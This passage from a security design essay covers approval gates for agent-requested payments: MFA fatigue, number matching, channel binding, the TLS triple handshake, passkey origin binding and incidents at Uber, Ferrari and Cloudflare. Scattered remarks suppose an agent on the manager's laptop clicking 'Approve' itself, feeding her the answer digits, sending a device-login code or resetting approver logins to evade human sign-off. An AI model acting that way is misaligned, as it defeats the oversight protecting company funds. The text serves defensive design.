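The third rule has become stricter. Some systems showed the same secret on both channels and asked the user to approve if the two matched. NIST's *Change Log* lists this method as no longer allowed, because people may approve without comparing anything. NIST says this has happened when attackers sent so many requests that users approved one to make the requests stop. Choosing the right number from a short list doesn't meet the rule either, since the user can guess. An approval step that relies on people comparing CIBA binding messages has the same weakness as the disallowed method, since they can approve without comparing the messages.

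NIST lets the secret travel in either direction, but a gate should only show the code in the chat and have the manager type it into her phone. The agent can read that code but can't answer for her. If she instead typed a code from her phone into the chat, the agent would get a working code.

The latest revision also removed a ban on internet phone numbers. A company that uses agents may want to keep that ban, because people often receive calls and texts to these numbers on their computers, where an agent may be running.

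Even when a system follows all these rules, NIST doesn't consider out-of-band authentication resistant to phishing. A person can still type a genuine code into a fake page.

### Weaknesses of text messages and phone calls

The phone company controls where text messages and phone calls arrive, so sending them to the approver's phone does not guarantee a channel separate from the agent. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the company to move the victim's number to the criminal's SIM card. The criminal can also have the number moved to another phone company. Either way, the criminal then receives the victim's codes. NIST says systems should check for signs of such changes before sending a code.

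The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025 and about 25 times as many about business email compromise. SIM swaps are probably undercounted because they are often one step in a larger theft, which victims may report as something else. Still, companies should probably worry more about people being tricked than about stolen phone numbers. An agent may be able to read a manager's texts without hijacking anything if they also appear on her computer.

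In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would stop sending text and voice codes for Entra ID, its login service for organizations. It said that attackers increasingly intercept or phish such codes and that SIM swapping has become easier. The announcement gave one end date, but Microsoft (2026) has since published a longer schedule:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | Passkeys became the default, and Microsoft began prompting people who use text or voice codes to register one. |
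| February 1, 2027 | Microsoft stops sending text and voice codes to most users. |
| July 1, 2027 | It stops sending them to Global Administrators and external users. |

Organizations can keep using text and voice codes after these dates if they sign up with an outside phone provider. Global Administrator accounts are among the most powerful in a company, so it makes sense to move them to passkeys first, before July.

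An approval gate that sends text codes through Entra ID will soon need to replace them. Passkeys can do that, but a passkey login by itself doesn't approve a particular payment.

### When a separate phone is worth having

A second device added no measurable benefit in the agent tests by Kodathala and colleagues, so a company might reasonably ask whether it needs a phone app. However, those tests never compromised the display on the agent's computer, so they don't show whether a second device would help in that case. They do suggest that a company should build an accurate card before spending money on extra devices.

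How much the phone helps depends mostly on where the agent runs. If the agent runs on a server and has no access to the manager's laptop, a phone helps mainly if someone else has put malware on the laptop. If the agent runs on her laptop and can execute commands or control the mouse, it might be able to change the card or click "Approve" itself. A separate phone protects against this, and using one is a small burden for a $248,000 payment.

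A phone can stop being an independent channel. If the manager later installs an assistant that can read her phone's screen and tap its buttons, the company has to go through the list of channels again. She might then need a separate device that has its own screen and only handles approvals.

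## Choosing the challenge the approver must answer

A separate phone gives the finance manager a safe place to answer, but the designer must still decide what she has to do there. The challenge must provide evidence that the answer came from her and make her look at the payment. Most challenges come from login systems, which only had to establish who was answering.

| Challenge | What a correct answer proves | Can someone relay it? | Does it make her look at the action? |
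|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "approve" | Someone with her unlocked phone tapped the button | Yes. An attacker can start a request and wait for her tap | No |
| Type a one-time code | Someone had a current code from her device | Yes. She can type it into a fake page or read it out | No |
| Match a number by typing it from the requesting screen into the phone | Someone with her phone knew the number | Yes. An attacker can tell her the number | No, only at the number |
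| Answer a private question | Someone knew the answer | Yes. An attacker can ask her the same question | No |
| Compare a short string on two devices | Someone confirmed a match, perhaps without comparing | Yes. A fake page can show her the attacker's string | No, only at the string |
| Sign a fresh value with a key | Her key signed that value | Yes, unless the signature is valid only for one website or connection | No, unless her device shows her the action first |

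A signature is the best evidence of who answered the challenge, but the approver may need only a tap or a fingerprint to produce it. None of the challenges in the table reliably gets the approver's attention, so the approval gate has to do that some other way.

A server must also record which one-time codes have been used, or it may accept them again. Tipping, Tahboub and Bodige (2026), in *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties*, built a test login system and submitted one time-based code to ten sessions, all of which accepted it. When the server kept a list of used codes, only one session accepted the code. But the list was stored in memory, so restarting the server erased it and the old code worked again. A gate should therefore keep its record of used answers in permanent storage.

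### Repeated prompts at Uber

In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's internal systems after a contractor accepted a login prompt. Uber's *Security update* (2022), written while the investigation was still going on, describes these events:

1. Malware on the contractor's personal device exposed their Uber password, which the attacker probably bought on the dark web.
2. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which blocked access at first.
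3. The contractor eventually accepted one.
4. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions on tools including Slack.

The attacker also accessed or downloaded information from a tool that Uber's finance team used to manage some invoices. Uber had not seen any access to the systems that run its public apps.

HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again* reports that the attacker claimed to have texted an Uber employee while posing as corporate IT and persuaded the employee to reveal a password. Uber doesn't mention this in its account and gives a different likely source.

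A harder challenge might have stopped a contractor who tapped "approve" by mistake or to end the interruptions. It would probably have done less to stop someone who trusted a supposed IT worker enough to give away a password.

Attackers don't always need to prompt the same person repeatedly. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1 percent of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If an attacker had the passwords of 100 employees and sent each of them one prompt, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A limit on repeated requests to one person would not prevent this.

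People are much easier to fool when they are expecting a prompt. In *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in “Just Tap” Push-based Authentication*, Prakash, Chua and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker logging in at the same moment as the real user, with 75 pairs of users and attackers. Only 5 percent of the users raised doubts, and most approved both requests. Some were used to getting duplicate prompts because of network delays. A manager who works with an agent all day is more like these users than like someone who gets an unexpected login prompt.

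### Number matching

With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the user must type into an app on their phone. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains why this discourages attackers from flooding users with prompts. Each login attempt produces a new number on the attacker's screen, and a user who can't see that screen doesn't know what to type. Microsoft uses two digits, so a blind guess is right roughly 1 time in 100.

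Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app in 2023. The evidence that it works is encouraging but limited. Weinert says that number matching, together with showing the app and the location of the login, eliminated these attacks in studies of live customer environments. He doesn't say how many people the studies covered or how much each measure contributed.

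Meyer, Burt and colleagues, also at Microsoft, found that multi-factor login reduced the risk of compromise by 98.56 percent for accounts with leaked credentials. That figure covers multi-factor login in general, so it doesn't show how much protection number matching adds.

Number matching is much weaker if the attacker can talk to the user. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes software that lets a caller control the fake pages in a victim's browser during the call. The caller logs in to the real site with the stolen password, sees the number there and asks the victim to enter it. Okta, which sells login services, recommends passkeys or its own phishing-resistant product instead.

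Criminals have since used the move to passkeys as a pretext. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a campaign, active since April, in which callers tell employees that they need to register a new passkey. A fake site can ask the employee to enter a number in their authenticator app, which would let the attacker into the account to register their own passkey. Bordjiba inferred much of this from the site's code, and Okta had not directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts. Even so, a company should require at least as strong a check for adding an approver's key as it does for a payment.

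An agent that asks for approval is in much the same position as the caller. It can write "Please enter 47 to release the supplier payment" in the company chat, and the manager has no reason to find this odd because the agent is supposed to contact her. Number matching would still stop her from approving a request she knew nothing about and help her tell two simultaneous requests apart, but it wouldn't make her read the account number.

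Comparing two codes is weaker still, and research supports NIST's decision to stop accepting that method. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025), 65 people each completed 24 simulated logins, comparing a code on the login screen with one on their phone. They correctly approved 98.5 percent of genuine logins on a computer and 95.8 percent on a phone, but approved about half of the fraudulent ones. Six-character codes did not work significantly better than four-character codes. The study took place in a lab, though, and did not use participants' own accounts.

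Prakash and colleagues suggest having the user copy something other than a number, such as by dragging a key in the direction shown on the login screen. Participants in their usability study liked several versions about as much as tapping. With only eight possible directions, a random answer would be right one time in eight. Copying a direction, like copying a number, also wouldn't make an approver read a payment.

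### The personal question at Ferrari

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and mentioned a secret acquisition. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that a phone call followed, in which the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and asked for help with a currency transaction for a confidential deal.

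The executive noticed the caller's slightly mechanical intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Unnamed people familiar with the incident gave this account, and Ferrari declined to comment.

The question worked well because the executive made it up on the spot about something recent, so the caller could not prepare for it. But an assistant with access to Vigna's correspondence could search years of records while the executive was still talking, and might have found the answer in a message, a calendar note or a bookshop receipt. Meeting transcripts would also give it many conversations that nobody deliberately wrote down.

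Private questions are even weaker when software checks the answers. The Ferrari executive could judge a vague answer for himself, but a gate needs stored answers for comparison. Anyone who sees an answer once can use it again, so the company would have to keep creating new secrets. NIST doesn't allow systems to prompt people to use security questions when they choose passwords.

Asking a personal question is still a sensible response to a strange phone call, especially if the answer has never been written down. A wrong answer should end the call, although honest people sometimes forget. But a correct answer isn't enough to justify releasing $248,000, because it shows only that the caller knew a fact.

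### Typing numbers without knowing what they mean

British banks once tried to make customers' answers depend on the payment by giving them handheld card readers. The customer inserted a bank card, entered a PIN and, for some transactions, typed in further numbers. The reader then displayed a code to enter on the bank's website. In *Optimised to Fail*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) worked out how the readers functioned and found several weaknesses at two banks.

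NatWest's website gave the customer eight digits to type into the reader. For a transfer, the first four were random and the last four came from the recipient's account number. A customer who knew this could check the last four against the account she meant to pay, but to anyone else they were part of a long number. Barclays had the customer enter the full account number and the amount, but its reader labeled the account number only "REF:".

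In both systems, the code depended on the recipient's account. This protected customers only if they understood that typing those digits meant agreeing to pay that account. Drimer and colleagues called the instructions complicated and unintuitive, and thought it likely that a fake website could get customers to enter a criminal's details. They inferred this from analyzing the system and did not test it on customers.

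The readers also used the same field for a random challenge in one mode and an account number in another, so a code for a supposed test payment of £0 could also be a valid answer to a different question. The risk was low at the time because the one bank whose reader accepted £0 didn't use the other mode. The German version avoided the problem with a prefix that determined which question the device displayed, such as "account number". The prefix was also used to calculate the code.

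NatWest's four random digits were too few to guarantee a fresh answer. Suppose a criminal has collected a card's answers to 100 random challenges and can get 100 new challenges from the bank. That gives 10,000 pairs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, so the chance that at least one new challenge repeats an old one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. By comparison, NIST requires at least 64 random bits in a value that a key will sign.

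Despite these faults, *Chip Authentication Programme (CAP) vulnerabilities*, the University of Cambridge's summary of the same research, describes the readers as an improvement on static passwords. The lesson for an approval gate is to let software ensure freshness, since it can handle long random values, and to ask people only for numbers they can understand.

### Looking up the supplier's account

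For the supplier payment, the finance manager could look up the account already in the company's supplier file. Her phone would show this before the full card:

```
248,000.00 USD to Example Components Ltd

Open this supplier's file in the accounting system.
What are the last four digits of the bank account on file?

[ _ _ _ _ ]
```

The request then continues as follows:

1. She opens the file herself and doesn't follow a link from the agent.
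2. She types 4170, and the gate checks this against its own copy of the file.
3. The full card appears with an extra line: "You entered 4170. This payment goes to an account ending in 8293."
4. She rejects the payment or approves it with her key.

The question appears on a separate screen because the card shows the old account number, which would give away the answer. Using a separate screen also means the card doesn't have to change while the approver is reading it.

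If she types 8293, the gate should stop the payment and alert someone. She may have copied the digits from the new invoice, or someone may have tampered with the file on her screen. In either case, she believes the new account is the one on file.

A blind guess at the four digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right if every ending is equally likely, and three different guesses have a 3 in 10,000 chance. The digits stay the same from one request to the next, so each wrong guess rules out one possibility. Someone who could make three new guesses on each of 100 requests would have a 3 percent chance overall. The gate should count wrong answers for each supplier across all requests and lock after three.

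NIST allows up to 100 wrong attempts in a row before a system must disable a login method. That gives an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code, but a 1 in 100 chance of guessing a four-digit one. NIST also requires codes that people look up to have at least six digits and to work only once. The supplier's digits fail both rules, so they can't prove the manager's identity. Her key has to do that, and the digits only help direct her attention.

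The last four digits can't replace the check on the full account number. Suppose a fraud group controls 100 bank accounts and can pose as any of a company's 1,000 suppliers. Of the 100,000 possible pairs, about ten would share their last four digits by chance. Drimer and colleagues raised a similar concern about NatWest's use of only four digits. A matching ending doesn't get the fraudster past the gate, because the gate compares the whole number and the approver's signature covers the whole action record.

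With this question, she can't approve by reflex and has to open a record that the agent didn't write. She also comes to the card with the old account's digits in mind, so the new ones should stand out. This is more useful than copying a random number because the digits are relevant to the decision. The benefit is plausible, but the studies of login prompts don't measure it, and a manager in a hurry might still type the digits and ignore the line below.

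The agent can also weaken the question by giving her the answer. Even if it can't open the supplier file, it may find the old account number on past invoices and post the last four digits in the chat. The company could ask for something that never appears on invoices, such as an internal file number, but that wouldn't help her check where the money is going. The account digits seem the better choice because, even if she gets them from the agent and skips the lookup, she still sees on the card that they don't match the payment.

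Each lookup might take a minute, and a typing mistake or an outage in the accounting system could delay a genuine payment. The check also doesn't work for a new supplier with no account on file. If managers had to do it for every payment, they would soon memorize the digits or keep a list beside the keyboard. It is best kept for large payments and changed accounts, where a minute adds little to a one-day wait.

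The question also depends on the supplier's file being correct. If a fraudster has persuaded someone to put the new account in the file, the manager will look up 8293, type it correctly and see a match. Changing an account in the file therefore needs the same approvals as paying the new account, including the purchasing officer's call to the supplier.

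## Binding the answer to the channel it was meant for

The signature that releases the supplier payment covers the recipient, the account and the amount, but it does not yet identify the page the request came from. An attacker could copy the gate's approval page, show the finance manager a $300 payment there and have her phone sign the challenge for the $248,000 one. The attacker would then pass her signature to the gate, where every check would succeed. To stop this relay attack, the gate needs evidence that she answered on its own page or over its own connection.

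### A correct answer through someone else's tunnel

Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg described an early form of the attack in 2003. It affects networks where a device sets up an encrypted tunnel to an authentication server and then logs in through the tunnel. Hartman, Wasserman and Zhang (2013), in *Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) Mutual Cryptographic Binding*, trace the messages:

1. A laptop tries to connect to a service, and the attacker intercepts the attempt.
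2. The attacker opens a tunnel to the authentication server, which doesn't yet know who is at the other end.
3. The server sends a login challenge through the tunnel.
4. The attacker takes the challenge out of the tunnel and passes it to the laptop as an ordinary login.
5. The laptop returns the correct answer.
6. The attacker sends that answer through the tunnel. The server accepts it, and the service connects the attacker in the laptop's place.

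The server treated the laptop that sent the answer and the attacker who owned the tunnel as one party. The attack worked without anyone breaking the tunnel or guessing the answer.

The attack needs a laptop that will use the same login method both inside and outside a tunnel. One remedy is for the server never to offer a method both ways. The other is to make whoever is at the far end of the tunnel prove they know a secret key that the login produced, which the attacker can't do because they only forwarded messages and never learned the key.

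An approval gate can easily apply the first remedy by giving the manager an approval key that works with no other system. An attacker then can't disguise an approval as a routine login somewhere else.

The second remedy protects the server but not necessarily the user. Hartman and colleagues give the example of a compromised print server that poses as a financial application. It sets up its own tunnel with the user's device and forwards the login to the real authentication server. Print servers legitimately take part in logins on that network, so the authentication server sends the print server the key. The print server can then give the expected proof, and the user's device accepts it as the financial application. Hartman and colleagues recommend basing the proof on a key that the authentication server doesn't give to intermediaries. The manager faces an equivalent danger if a false gate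 sends her false cards, so her approval app should check the gate's identity before it displays anything.

### Adding the connection to the answer

Williams (2007), in *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels*, sets out the general method. Both ends of a connection compute a value b from the connection itself, and the person's device includes it in the answer:

```
answer = Sign(key, H(challenge ‖ b))
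```

In a relay attack, the manager's phone is connected to the attacker, and the attacker is connected to the gate. The first connection has the value b₁ and the second has b₂. The phone signs the challenge together with b₁. The gate checks the signature against b₂ and rejects it because it doesn't match. The attacker can't replace b₁ with b₂ because that would require a new signature made with the manager's key.

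This works only if the attacker can't make the two values equal, and Williams requires this of any such value. The session ID in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, doesn't meet this requirement because the server picks it. An attacker who poses as the server could give the victim the same ID that the real server assigned to the attacker.

Williams distinguishes values that identify one particular connection from values that identify only its endpoint, such as the server's public key. He also requires applications to withhold confidential information until the check is complete. A gate that follows this rule wouldn't send the supplier's account details to the manager's phone until it had verified that nobody was in between.

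### A unique value that repeated

In 2010, Altman, Williams and Zhu defined a value called tls-unique in *Channel Bindings for TLS*. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. Near the end, each side sends a "finished" message computed from those keys and a log of the handshake so far. The tls-unique value is the first of these messages. This seemed safe because any difference between two handshakes should change that message.

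Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2014), in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, found a way to make it repeat. They used a shortcut called resumption, in which a client that has connected recently reuses the old secret in a shorter handshake. With the names from Lowe's attack, it goes like this:

1. Alice connects to Mallory's server while Mallory connects to Bob's. Mallory forwards each side's random values to the other but gives Alice his own certificate, the file that proves a server's identity.
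2. Alice chooses a secret and encrypts it for Mallory. He decrypts it, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Both connections now use the same keys, but their tls-unique values still differ because the two logs contain different certificates.
3. Alice later resumes her session with Mallory. He resumes his with Bob and forwards the messages unchanged. The short handshake contains no certificates, so the two logs are identical, and so are the tls-unique values.
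4. Alice logs in with a challenge-response protocol that includes tls-unique. Mallory forwards her messages, and Bob accepts him as Alice.

Step 2 uses the same trick Lowe found in 1995, and it works for much the same reason. The short handshake left out the identity of the server Alice had reached, just as Bob's reply had left out his name.

The attack works only if Alice is willing to connect to Mallory's server and accept his certificate, and both she and Bob allow resumption. The name "triple handshake" comes from a version with a third handshake, in which Alice identifies herself with her own certificate. Bhargavan and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this family on mainstream browsers, VPN software, and mail and chat servers. By then tls-unique had been a published standard for about four years.

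A year later, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015) published a repair, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*. It changes how the two sides compute the master secret, from which they derive all their other keys. PRF is a function that turns its inputs into key material:

```
before:  master secret = PRF(shared secret, both random values)
after:   master secret = PRF(shared secret, digest of the handshake)
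```

The handshake includes the server's certificate, so if Mallory substitutes his own, he can no longer make the two connections share a master secret.

TLS 1.3, the next version of the protocol, came out in 2018 without a channel binding because nobody had analyzed whether one would be safe. *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3* (Whited, 2022) defines one called tls-exporter, a 32-byte value that each side derives from the connection's keys using a fixed label. TLS 1.3 always gives each connection its own master secret, so the 2014 problem doesn't arise.

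Whited allows only one authentication per connection and requires the application to close the connection afterwards. The tls-exporter value identifies a connection, not the particular login that runs over it, so a message from one login might otherwise work in another on the same connection. An approval app that stays connected all day would break this rule if it used tls-exporter for each answer. It could instead open a new connection for every approval, which takes a fraction of a second. The gate still needs the nonce and the payment's digest, because channel binding shows where an answer came from but not what it approves.

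RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), a new edition of the TLS 1.3 standard, replaced the specifications for TLS 1.2 and the 2015 repair in July 2026. An auditor may still find tls-unique in older products, where it is unsafe after resumption unless both sides use the repaired master secret.

### What a passkey signs

Most approvers will answer in a browser, where strict channel binding never caught on. An earlier edition of NIST's guidelines let some security keys reach the highest login level if they came with Token Binding, a form of channel binding. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, pointed out to NIST that most major browser makers had since withdrawn support for Token Binding.

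Passkeys rely on the site's address instead. The World Wide Web Consortium published the current version of the standard, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August. When a site asks for a signature, the browser assembles a short record called the client data, and the passkey signs its digest along with some data from the device:

```
client data = (type of request, challenge, origin)

signature = Sign(passkey, H(site name) ‖ flags ‖ counter
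                          ‖ H(client data))
```

The origin is the address of the page that made the request, such as `https://approvals.example.com`. The browser fills it in, so the page can't falsify it. The flags record whether someone touched the device and whether the device checked a PIN, fingerprint or face. For the supplier payment, the challenge is the value c that the gate computed from the action record. According to *Web Authentication*, signing the full origin prevents anyone from replaying the answer at a different origin.

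Suppose the manager follows a link to `approvals-example.com`, a copy of the gate's page that an attacker runs:

1. The attacker obtains a genuine challenge from the gate.
2. The fake page asks her browser to sign it with the passkey for `approvals.example.com`. The browser compares that name with the page's own address and refuses.
3. The fake page asks for a passkey that belongs to its own address. She has never created one, so her phone has nothing to sign with.
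4. The attacker persuades her to create one. Her phone makes a new key, and everything it signs contains the fake address. The gate has no record of that key and rejects the answer.

Even if the manager is fooled throughout, the attacker gets nothing that works at the gate. A one-time code would have failed here because she could have typed it into the fake page.

The gate must check the type of request, the challenge and the origin. *DefaultPasskeyHandler.cs*, a file in Microsoft's passkey software, lists these three checks for registering a new passkey. The origin check is easy to get wrong. A passkey registered for `example.com` also works on pages such as `wiki.example.com`, and an agent may well have permission to publish on the company wiki. If the agent asked for an approval there, the signed data would contain the wiki's address as the origin, and the gate would catch this only if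 it compared the whole address.

The latest WebAuthn standard also lets one passkey cover at least five related domains (PPC Land, *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*). That suits a shop with several national sites, but an approval gate should register its passkeys for one address that serves nothing else and accept answers only from that address.

Origin binding doesn't protect against changes to the genuine page. Bybit's signers saw a false transaction on the real Safe{Wallet} website, so an address check would have passed. A gate's page therefore shouldn't load scripts from any system the agent can change.

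### The site's name and the single connection

NIST's current guidelines treat these as two different ways to resist phishing. Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*, written about a draft of the guidelines, calls them channel binding and verifier name binding. The verifier is the system that checks the answer, so origin binding in passkeys is a form of verifier name binding.

| | Channel binding | Origin binding |
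|---|---|---|
| What the answer contains | A value from one connection | The site's address |
| Lookalike site relays a challenge | Answer fails | Answer fails |
| Attacker has a false certificate for the real address and can redirect traffic | Answer fails | Answer may succeed |
| Company proxy decrypts traffic to inspect it | Answer fails, even if the request is honest | Answer succeeds |
| Use in browsers | Largely withdrawn | Built into passkeys |

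The third row shows the real security difference. Williams notes that a binding based on a name in a certificate depends on how well someone verified that name. An attacker who got a certificate for `approvals.example.com` and redirected the manager's traffic could pass her browser's check. Doing both is far harder than registering a lookalike address, which anyone can do in minutes.

For a gate that runs in the browser, passkeys are the practical choice. A company that builds its own approval app controls both ends of the connection and can add tls-exporter, or store the gate's public key in the app so that the app connects only to the gate. It should first find out where its encrypted connections end, because large sites often decrypt traffic on a separate machine in front of the application, and the gate can't check a value from a connection that ends on another machine.

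### Cloudflare and Twilio in 2022

On July 20, 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages within a minute (Cloudflare, 2022). The texts linked to `cloudflare-okta.com`, a copy of the company's login page at a domain the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The fake page asked for a username and password, sent them to the attackers immediately, and then asked for a one-time code. The attackers could have used that code on the real page before it expired.

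Three employees, at most 4 percent of those who got the text, entered their passwords. The attackers tried the passwords on the real site but couldn't log in, because Cloudflare requires every employee to use a physical security key with origin binding and doesn't use one-time codes. Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, a communications software company.

Cloudflare had other defenses, including staff who began reporting the texts within a minute, and it sells some of the products it credits. But its logs show that login attempts with correct passwords failed at the security key, which is direct evidence that the key stopped them. Confidence in the keys comes mainly from knowing why the relay can't work, because three failures in three attempts are weak statistical evidence. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they are consistent with a true success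 rate of up to 63 percent, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

The comparison with Twilio is less informative because Cloudflare didn't explain in its account how Twilio's employees logged in. Cloudflare also reported that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing attack since giving its staff keys. That record covers more than one afternoon, though both companies could only count the attacks they noticed.

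None of the three employees reached the fake page's next stage, which offered a download of remote-control software. The attackers could have used it to operate a victim's computer. Origin binding wouldn't stop an attacker who used that software to open the genuine site in the employee's own browser. Cloudflare says other software on its computers would have blocked the installation.

### Adoption and measured protection

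Phishing-resistant login has spread quickly since then, but most published figures measure how many people use it rather than how many break-ins it prevented.

| Source | Who | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Employees of its business customers, January 2024 to January 2025 | Use of phishing-resistant methods rose from 8.6% to 14.0% | Adoption |
| Microsoft | Its own users and devices, November 2025 | 99.6% covered | Adoption |
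| FIDO Alliance | 1,400 organizations, April 2026 | 30% mainly use passkeys, and 57% mainly use methods open to phishing | Adoption, by survey |
| FIDO Alliance | 945 organizations that had begun using passkeys, April 2026 | 32% report fewer phishing incidents | Outcome, by survey |
| Cloudflare | At least 76 employees, one attack in July 2022 | Three lost passwords, and no attacker got in | Outcome, from logs |

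The Okta figures come from *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025), which draws on billions of logins. Liu gives the methods high security scores, but the scores don't use data on account takeovers. Passkeys account for little of the growth. SC Media's *Phishing-resistant authentication is taking off* reports that use of the passkey standard, which also covers physical security keys, rose only from 3 to 3.2 percent. Use of Okta's own product, FastPass, rose from 6.7 to 13.3 percent.

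Microsoft gave its 99.6 percent figure in a May 2026 post about passkeys. The figure shows that a very large company can move nearly everyone to stronger login, which is useful to know if you expect staff to refuse, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the move stopped.

The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) comes closest to a broad measure of results, but its 32 percent figure is weak evidence. The respondents were managers who answered an online survey for an organization that promotes passkeys. They didn't report how many incidents they had before and after, and a company that adopts passkeys often tightens other controls at the same time. Some of the other 68 percent may have had few incidents to begin with or may not count them, so the figure doesn't mean that passkeys failed at those companies.

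The best large-scale measurement is still the Microsoft study by Meyer and colleagues, but its data don't separate the effect of origin binding from that of other multi-factor login. The case for requiring passkeys at an approval gate therefore rests on the protocol's design, supported by a few well-documented attacks.

### Ways around the passkey

None of this helps if an attacker can avoid the passkey. Microsoft warns that an account is only as secure as its weakest credential, and many accounts have several. In January 2025, 93 percent of the users in Liu's data still used a password for some logins. A fake page can say the passkey isn't working and ask for a texted code instead, and an employee who has used such codes before may see nothing wrong.

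A gate should accept no weaker method for payments in the two highest tiers. This is only workable if one person's lost phone can't stop the company's payments. Each approver can register two keys and keep one in a safe, and the company can name a deputy with the same authority. Of the 1,243 organizations in the FIDO Alliance survey that felt confident about restoring lost access, 41 percent cited registering more than one credential or device as a reason.

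#### Resets through the help desk

An attacker who can't use the manager's key may call the help desk, claim to be her and ask for a new one. Microsoft says attackers have long hijacked account recovery this way. Its login service for organizations now lets people regain access with a government ID and a face check, and in January 2027 it will stop accepting security questions for password resets. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 40 percent of the confident organizations relied on a manager or colleague to vouch for the employee. A fake voice or video call could deceive that person, as it did the employee at Arup.

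Few companies have more than a dozen people who can approve large payments, so the process can be stricter than one designed for every employee. The approver can appear in person before two colleagues, one of whom knows her. The new key should start working only after a day, and the gate should notify her old phone and the other approvers immediately. If the real approver still has her phone, she can then cancel the change.

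Companies increasingly use agents on the help desk. An agent that can reset an approver's login could get around every protection on the payment, even if it has no payment tool. The list of what an agent can reach should include login resets, and no agent should be able to reset an approver's login.

#### Registering the attacker's key

NIST ranks logins at three levels of assurance, and a password alone can be enough for the lowest. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (2025) argues that a gap in NIST's current guidelines lets someone who has logged in at the lowest level add a key that qualifies for a higher one. An attacker with a stolen password could then register a strong key of their own. Origin binding would not stop this attacker, because their signatures would be genuine and would name the right site.

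A gate accepts a new key only if an existing key of the same strength authorizes it. If the manager still has a working key, she signs the registration with it, and the card on her phone names the new device. If she has no working key, she has to go through recovery in person.

Synced passkeys need the same care because a cloud account can copy them to the approver's other devices, which may include the laptop where an agent runs. Among organizations in the FIDO Alliance survey that identified technical or recovery barriers, 39 percent worried that synced passkeys could be exported. For the highest tiers, a gate can require keys that never leave the device that created them. It should also check the flag showing that the user was verified by PIN, fingerprint or face, since a touch alone doesn't show who made it.

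#### Approving someone else's device

Some services let people log in on a television or a new computer by entering a short code on their phone. The phone opens the genuine site, the passkey works as intended, and the service then logs in whichever device displayed the code. If the code came from an attacker, the attacker's device gets access. Origin binding can't prevent this, because the person was on the right site.

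An agent could easily send the manager such a code with a plausible request to "reconnect" the payment system. The simplest protection is for the gate not to offer this kind of login. Each device should answer with its own registered key, and adding a device should count as registering a key.

#### Sessions stolen after login

After a login, a website usually gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains such a cookie can impersonate the user. Malware on the manager's laptop, or an agent with access to the browser's files, could copy it without using her passkey.

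Channel ID, a design for tying cookies to a key on the device, was in Chrome and on Google's servers by 2014. The triple handshake attack defeated it after a session was resumed, so its designers added a digest of the original handshake to what the device signs.

A gate can avoid relying on the cookie for approvals by requiring a fresh signature over each payment's challenge. A thief with the manager's cookie could then read her open requests and perhaps reject some, but couldn't approve any. Changing limits, approvers and keys should also require a fresh signature. Many applications ask for a passkey once in the morning and accept clicks for the rest of the day. Doing this in an approval gate would remove most of the benefit, since the signature would show only that the manager had logged in.

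### The judgment that remains

People are poor at telling a genuine page from a good copy. Even the three employees at Cloudflare, which sells protection against such copies, were fooled. With origin binding, the browser and the gate compare the addresses, so the payment is safe from that attack even if the manager mistakes the copy for the genuine site.

The binding doesn't help her decide whether paying is wise. An agent seeking approval for the fraudulent supplier payment can send her a link to the real site instead of a fake one, and there she will see an accurate card and sign it with her own key over the right connection.

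## Checking the reason given for the action

When the finance manager signs an accurate card on the genuine page, every check at the gate succeeds, even if the request began with a forged letter about the supplier's new bank account. The signed values would be the same if the account really belonged to the supplier, so the gate can't detect the fraud by checking them. If she also signed the letter's digest, that would prove only which letter she relied on, since a forged letter has a valid digest too.

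### What signed evidence proves

The company could insist on signed evidence, such as a letter with the supplier's digital signature. Getting from that signature to a correct account number takes three steps:

1. The signature is valid, so someone with the supplier's key signed this exact letter.
2. Nobody else has the key, so the letter came from the supplier.
3. Whoever wrote the letter knew the account number and gave it honestly, so the number is right.

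A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the letter. An outsider could sign it if the supplier protects its key poorly, and the people who wrote the letter could give the wrong number. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which draws on data from British banks and other payment firms, criminals behind invoice scams often intercept emails or take over an email account. A message from a hijacked account can pass every technical check on its sender because it does come from the supplier's mail system.

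The letter's subject also matters. The supplier knows its own bank account but not whether the manufacturer's production line is about to stop, so its signature on a statement about the production line would be weak evidence. For each claim, the company has to find someone who would know whether it is true and has no reason to lie.

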